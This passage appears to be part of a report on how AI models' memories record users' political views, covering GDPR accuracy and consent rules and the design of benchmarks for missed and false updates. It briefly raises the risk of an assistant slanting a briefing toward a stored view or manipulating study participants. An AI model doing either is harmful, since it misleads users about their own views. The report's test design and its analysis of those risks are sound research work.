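If an assistant stores no political views, nobody can steal or misuse a long-term record of them. Not storing them also prevents some of the errors that matter most here. Claude can't slant Dana's briefing towards a stored view or record a change of mind that hasn't happened.

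The drawback is that the assistant has no record of her January declaration to compare with her summer remarks, so it can't notice a possible change or tell her later how her opinion developed. It would also have to ask which side the piece should take each time she wanted a speech or a letter, although that question is quick to answer.

Turning the setting on partway through could be worse than leaving it off. If Dana turned it on in June, Claude could save her three favourable remarks but would have no entry for her earlier opposition. Anyone reading that record would think she had always leaned towards nuclear power. A system that starts recording a stance partway through should show when the record begins, and could ask the user whether she wants to add anything from before then.

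The exclusion is also incomplete. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats as well as its memory, and those chats include Dana's January conversation about campaign letters unless she deletes it. Claude's memory is also meant to keep details of a user's projects. Letters against a reactor are both a project and a political activity, so the system might either keep or exclude them.

### What European law requires

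The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU rights over such records. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Under Article 16, a person can require a company to correct inaccurate data about her and can complete a partial record, for example by adding her own statement.

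Whether data are accurate depends on what they are for, which is a reason to date entries. "Opposes nuclear power" becomes inaccurate if Dana changes her mind, while "said in January that she opposed nuclear power" stays true. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an exam candidate can't use the right of correction to change his wrong answers afterwards, because the script records what he knew at the time. By analogy, Dana could probably require the company to stop presenting her January view as current, but not to rewrite what she said then. She may have separate grounds for asking the company to erase the entry.

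Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs unless an exception applies. The most obvious exception for an assistant is the user's explicit consent. Claude's opt-in setting looks designed with this sort of rule in mind, but regulators and courts would have to decide whether it meets the legal standard.

These rules cover inferred views as well as stated ones. In *Nowak*, the court held that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, it held that Article 9 also covers information from which others can deduce something sensitive. Dana's remark about keeping the grid steady may reveal no political opinion by itself, but an entry that records it as "supports nuclear power" probably does. She could correct that entry by stating her view, and the company would have little reason to prefer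 its own estimate. She would find it much harder to correct an inference that a model makes while answering and never stores, because she has no entry to point to.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. One amendment would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in AI systems despite efforts to keep them out. A memory that records political views on purpose would not obviously qualify. The existing text applies unless the EU adopts the amendments.

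### How much control users really have

The right to correct a record helps only people who know what is in it. The best evidence on how people use an assistant's memory comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their own data under the GDPR and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries. ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of them without being asked, and only 25 of the users had ever asked it to remember something.

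These figures come from the older system of saved memories. The researchers found requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some. They also counted requests to change the memory, not visits to the settings page, so the figures don't show how many people read their record. It seems unlikely that many check it regularly, since most never ask the assistant to remember anything.

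Users might want to check these records. About 7 per cent of entries held data in the GDPR's special categories, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. The 7 per cent is a rough estimate, because GPT-4o classified the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time. In a separate check, GPT-4o classified 77 per cent of entries as restating or summarising the user's words, and 9 per cent as having weak support or none. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but a system that handled politics in the same way would record a request for arguments against nuclear power as opposition to it.

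Even a user who reads everything the assistant shows may miss what shaped an answer. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's summary can omit details and that the list of sources may not show every factor. Dana could find nothing about nuclear power in the summary and still receive a briefing that draws on her January chat, with only the briefing's slant to alert her.

Deleting information is also harder than it looks. To remove it from ChatGPT, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the conversation it came from, along with any copies in files or connected apps. Claude's old summary dropped information from deleted chats, but its new entries stay until the user deletes them separately. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references to something but keeps the source. That suits a painful subject better than an outdated view, because the view could still affect answers,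 and the user would be even less likely to notice if ChatGPT no longer mentioned it.

Companies could make it less of a chore for users to control what an assistant remembers by showing them a disputed entry when it affects a task. Before writing the speech, the assistant could show Dana the January entry with its date and let her correct it there. Her correction should then update every entry that depends on the old one, and the assistant should offer to remove the original chat from later searches. Dana would still have some work to do, but only when she had a reason to do it.

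### Dana's answer

Suppose the assistant asks Dana which side the speech should take, and she says she no longer knows and would rather have three good questions for the engineers. A yes-or-no question about her January view might have pushed her into a position she doesn't hold.

The assistant should write the questions. If Dana has allowed it to store political views, it should also replace "unknown" with "undecided", add the September date and her own words, and keep the January declaration as part of her history. Being undecided is Dana's actual view, so leaving the entry as "unknown" would wrongly suggest that the assistant hadn't found out what she thinks.

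## Testing whether a system keeps up with change

Developers can check an assistant's record of an invented user because they decide when her views change. They should also write histories in which her views stay the same, since a system that detects change quickly may also record changes that didn't happen.

### Five versions of Dana

The invented case of Dana can serve as a test item. Testers write one set of conversations dated January to September and make five versions of it that differ only in a few messages about nuclear power.

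| Version | What Dana writes over the summer | Her view in September |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | The accident figures have persuaded her, and she wants the reactor to stay open | In favour |
| No change | Questions about the grid, with nothing about her own view | Against |
| Passing mood | Late one night, after a row with other campaigners, they can keep the reactor for all she cares | Against |
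| Role play | She wants to rehearse a debate in which she plays a supporter | Against |
| Change later reversed | The figures persuade her in June, but in August the waste problem changes her mind back | Against |

Each version ends with the same request for a letter to the local paper setting out her view. Because the histories otherwise match, any consistent difference between the letters must come from those few messages. Testers should run each history several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same input.

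Each history also has to contain enough evidence for a careful reader to get the answer right. People should read the histories first, and if they disagree about one, the testers should score it separately as a case where the system should be unsure. The test needs two versions of the real change, one where Dana states her new view and one where she only implies it, because a system may catch a plain statement but miss a hint.

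Matched histories already exist for a related problem, forgetting on request. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) uses 50 dialogues containing requests to forget something, each paired with a control version. It scores forgetting and continued usefulness separately, so a system can't do well by deleting everything. Each test question comes in a new session, so the system has to answer from memory. *PairPref* (2026) also uses paired examples, to test when a stored preference should guide an answer.

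### Counting both errors

The missed-update rate is the share of changed cases in which the system still acts on the user's old view. The false-update rate is the share of unchanged cases in which it acts on a view the user hasn't adopted. The mood and role-play versions count as unchanged. An answer that sets out both sides, or asks Dana what she thinks, counts as neither error. Testers should count such answers separately, because otherwise an assistant that always asked would get a perfect score.

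The delay is the number of conversations from when the user first gives enough evidence of her new view to when the system starts acting on it consistently. To measure it, testers have to question the system repeatedly, as *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does at several points along each history. They should question a copy of the memory, so that the test doesn't become part of what the system remembers. Some systems never adapt, and an average over those that do would hide this, so it is better to report what share had adapted after one, three and ten conversations. The reversed version gives two delays, one for each change.

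In an invented example, a test covers 100 users whose views have changed and 100 whose views have not. Of the unchanged users, 40 say nothing that conflicts with their old view, 30 express a passing mood and 30 play a role. A system that always goes by the latest remark is right about 95 of the changed users and wrong about the five whose last remark was a joke. It is also wrong about all 60 unchanged users who express a mood or play a role. The table compares this system with two other rules.

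| Rule | Missed updates, of 100 changed | False updates, of 100 unchanged | Correct, of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the latest remark | 5 | 60 | 67.5% |
| Wait for support from a second conversation | 20 | 10 | 85% |
| Never update | 100 | 0 | 50% |

On a benchmark made up only of changed cases, the latest-remark rule would score highest, at 95 per cent. Overall accuracy can mislead too, because it depends on how common change is. If only one case in ten were a real change, the rule that never updates would score highest, at 90 per cent, followed by the cautious rule at 89 per cent and the latest-remark rule at 45.5 per cent. Developers therefore need separate accuracy rates for changed and unchanged cases, and a single figure such as OpenAI's score for staying current can't replace them.

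The table leaves out the delay that the cautious rule adds. Its rates are also uncertain, since ten false updates in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 6 to 17 per cent.

### What existing benchmarks include

The best-known memory benchmarks contain parts of this design. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions about facts scattered through long chat histories. Users often reveal these facts indirectly, for example by asking about car insurance after buying a car. One type of question tests whether the system has noticed an updated fact, and 30 questions contain a false premise that it should not accept.

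*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, a test in which a model chooses the reply that best suits a user's current profile. Its simulated users mostly state their preferences, whereas those in its successor, *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), mostly reveal them while doing something else, such as polishing an email. In *PERMA*, preferences also emerge from requests and feedback. It sorts events into those that introduce a preference and those that refine one, so it puts less weight on outright reversals.

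Two other benchmarks focus on what a system should stop using. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents Memora, which simulates weeks or months of conversations and records what is true of the user after each one. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ICF-Bench, which tests whether a model can set aside interfering information in a conversation while keeping what is useful, as it must when a user explicitly takes something back.

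| Benchmark | Size | How changes appear | Cases without a change | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 500 questions | Often in passing | Many unchanged facts, few misleading remarks | No, mainly habits and circumstances |
| PersonaMem | Over 180 histories | Mostly stated | No matched version of the user | Mainly preferences |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 1,000 users, 5,000 test questions | Mostly implied | Stable preferences, hypotheticals and other people's messages | Some beliefs, but mainly tastes, health and background |
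| PERMA | 10 users, 808 events | Implied by requests and feedback | No matched version, but some inconsistent wishes | No, mainly tastes and plans |
| Memora | 10 users, 600 questions | Mostly stated | Entries that stay valid, and neutral conversations | No, tastes, activities and goals |
| ICF-Bench | About 2,000 dialogues | As information to set aside | A comparison without interference | Not its subject |

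Most of these tests include facts that stay the same, but give a system little reason to think those facts have changed. Wu and colleagues filled out their histories with conversations chosen not to conflict with the facts being tested. Uddin and colleagues had three language models check every conversation and reject any that added information beyond the simulated record. Both are sensible ways to keep the answer key correct, but they also remove the stray remarks that cause false updates.

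*PersonaMem-v2* does the most to reproduce the complications of real conversations. Some of its users test the chatbot with made-up examples or paste in messages that someone else wrote, and models did worse when they had to work out whose preference they were reading. *PERMA* adds inconsistency within a conversation, such as a user who asks for the biggest technology conference of the week and then complains that such events are too crowded. *HorizonBench* includes both changed and unchanged preferences, while every scenario in *STALE* contains a real change.

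None of the six benchmarks in the table pairs a user who changed an opinion with an otherwise identical user who didn't. *BeliefShift*, Myakala and colleagues' test of long dialogues, does cover opinions. A good score for keeping up with a user's taste in films is weak evidence that a system will keep up with her political views, because when people discuss politics they more often argue a side they don't hold or repeat what others say.

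### What the scores show

The *LongMemEval* results are from 2024 and are of little use for judging current assistants. In August of that year, ChatGPT running GPT-4o correctly answered 57.7 per cent of a sample of 97 questions, while GPT-4o reading the conversations directly answered 91.8 per cent. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as a chat went on. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0 scored about 50 per cent on PersonaMem in 2025, and TransMem has since scored higher.

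On PersonaMem-v2, Jiang and colleagues found that leading models chose the right reply 37 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four options. Accuracy was lower for preferences that changed over time. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, scored 53 per cent when it read the whole history and 55 per cent when it kept a short written memory instead. Liu and colleagues found that memory systems that link related events identified preferences more precisely than a search of the raw dialogues, but still had trouble keeping a consistent picture of the user over time.

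ICF-Bench shows most clearly why one ability should not be inferred from another. Models did well without interfering information but much worse with it, and models with better memory were not reliably better at setting information aside.

Memora goes further than most in penalising old information. For each question, it lists the current facts an answer should contain and the outdated ones it should leave out. The score is

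share of current facts included − λ × share of outdated facts included

with a minimum of zero, where λ is the outdated facts' share of everything on the two lists. If a question has three current facts and one outdated one, λ is 0.25, and an answer that includes all four scores 0.75. So an answer can still earn three-quarters of the marks while using a preference the user has dropped.

Even this mild penalty changes the rankings. Over a simulated month, the memory systems MemoryOS and A-Mem scored 112.8 and 112.0 out of 300 for including current facts, ahead of Nemori with 105.4. After the penalty for outdated facts, Nemori led with 90.0, followed by MemoryOS with 84.4 and A-Mem with 82.5. The average penalty for memory systems rose from 18.2 points over a week to 29.5 over three months. For language models reading the history directly, without extra reasoning, the penalty fell from 32.6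 to 17.8, but only because the older conversations no longer fitted into their input, so the models could not repeat outdated facts from them.

Uddin and colleagues examined a sample of 25 wrong recommendations from the best memory system and attributed 16 to outdated preferences. In one case, the system recommended a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

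*When Memory Spans Months*, a post from Genies, where some of the Memora team work, reports tests of four newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They scored between 13.0 and 25.2 out of 100 for remembering facts over three months, about the same as the older models. On recommendations, GPT-5.5 scored 73.1, well above the original study's best score of 53.4. But the new tests used only one of the ten simulated users, so the improvement may not hold for the others. The post also says that even the strongest systems reach only the low 20s for remembering over three months, although A-Mem scored 40.8 in the original study.

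### When the search fails

A wrong answer on these tests may have little to do with a change of view. Xiang and colleagues checked, for results on LongMemEval, LoCoMo, STALE and PersonaMem, whether the memory system had retrieved enough evidence and whether the answer was right. Depending on the benchmark, 47.4 to 66.1 per cent of samples had failed retrieval and a wrong answer, while 5.8 to 13.7 per cent had a wrong answer despite sufficient evidence. Failed retrieval therefore accounted for somewhere between 78 and 92 per cent of the wrong answers.

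Improving the search could raise these scores a lot without making the system any better at judging which of two views is current. Two systems with the same score may also need different fixes, because one might fail to find the user's latest remark while the other finds it but doesn't use it.

The smaller figures are shares of all samples, including the many in which the model never received the evidence, so they don't show that models use evidence well once they have it. At most 52.6 per cent of samples on any of the four benchmarks can have had sufficient evidence, so at least 11 per cent of the answers given with sufficient evidence must have been wrong. The true proportion may be much higher, as it was for LightMem on STALE.

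Testers can separate the two problems by repeating the test with only the relevant conversations. When Wu and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's accuracy was 87.0 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent when it read histories of about 115,000 tokens. If a system stores memories, testers should also check whether it saved the new remark and whether it revised the old entry.

### Simulated users and model judges

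Simulation supplies the correct answers, but simulated users change their minds more neatly than real people do. Memora's checks ensure that each change appears in the conversation, whereas a real user may never mention a change. Mitchell and colleagues add that most simulators cover only a few sessions and tend to drift into unrealistic situations over longer periods.

Stereotypes can also make a test too easy. If a language model writes the history of a grid employee, it may make her favour nuclear power because it associates grid employees with that view. An assistant with the same association would then get the right answer without reading the evidence. PersonaMem-v2 guards against this by including preferences that run against stereotype, and models did worse on them.

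Uddin and colleagues think real use is at least as hard as Memora, because real users give hints and contradictory signals that Memora lacks. But its simulated users average 1,991 conversations in three months, or about 22 a day, and make nearly five changes or deletions a day to what the system should remember. Few people talk to an assistant or change their information that often, so Memora may be harder than ordinary use in this respect.

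Language models usually mark the answers as well. The judge in *LongMemEval* agreed with human experts more than 97 per cent of the time. Memora takes a majority vote of three different models, which agreed with people on 88.3 per cent of judgements. Even that level of agreement can badly distort the measurement of a low error rate. If a system's true false-update rate is 5 per cent and the judge is wrong equally often in both directions, 88.3 per cent accuracy would produce a measured rate of about 15.5 per cent. Testers should therefore have people mark a sample of changed and unchanged cases, and estimate the judge's error rate separately for each.

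Using several judges helps less if they miss the same errors. For PersonaMem-v2, GPT-5 generated and checked the data, three copies of GPT-5-Chat graded the open-ended answers, and the leading models tested all came from OpenAI.

Real data avoid some of these problems but still don't establish what users' views are. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) uses the engagement histories of 200 anonymised people, and about 95 per cent of the signals in them are implicit. Such a history can show that someone kept reading about reactors, but not whether she approved of them.

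### Studying real users over months

To learn what real users think, researchers have to ask them outside the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pairing conversation records with established questionnaires, repeated at intervals. They warn that models that estimate people's attitudes from their writing give only weak, context-dependent approximations. Checking an assistant against such a model would compare one guess about the user with another.

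To track changing views, researchers could ask participants the same questions every month on a separate website. The answers must never reach the assistant, or it could update its record from the survey. The questions should let people say that they are undecided. Researchers would also need to ask everyone twice within a few days at the start, to see how much answers vary when views haven't changed. They could then count a change as real only if it was larger than this variation and still there a month later. Comparing the answers with the assistant's records and replies would give the missed-update rate, the false-update rate and a rough estimate of how long updates take.

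Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether the assistant changed anyone's mind, although they don't need one for those measures. They could randomly assign some participants to an assistant without memory and others to no assistant. They might also survey one group only at the start and end, because asking people about nuclear power every month may itself get them thinking about it.

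Field studies of people who already use an assistant would be more natural, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that these studies can't establish causes and that companies hold most of the data. Some people donate their chats to researchers, but the chats only record what a donor typed, so researchers also need surveys to learn what she thought.

Consent has to cover the chats, the stored memory, the survey answers and the links between them. People may reveal more in free text than they meant to, and Dana's chats could include the opinions of colleagues who never agreed to take part. Mitchell and colleagues suggest privacy techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to data before they leave a person's device. This works better for totals across many users than for checking one user's record against her own answers, which might have to happen on the device.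 Researchers also need safeguards against the assistant manipulating participants during the study.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people for six months and ask them about ten subjects, and one person in a hundred changes her mind on each subject every month. About 585 views would change. But if people discuss only one in twenty of those subjects with the assistant, it could notice only about 29 of the changes. If it missed six of them, its true missed-update rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 38 per cent, even if nobody dropped out of the study. Researchers could observe more changes by recruiting people before a local vote or another event likely to change minds, though those people would probably discuss the subject more openly than most users do.
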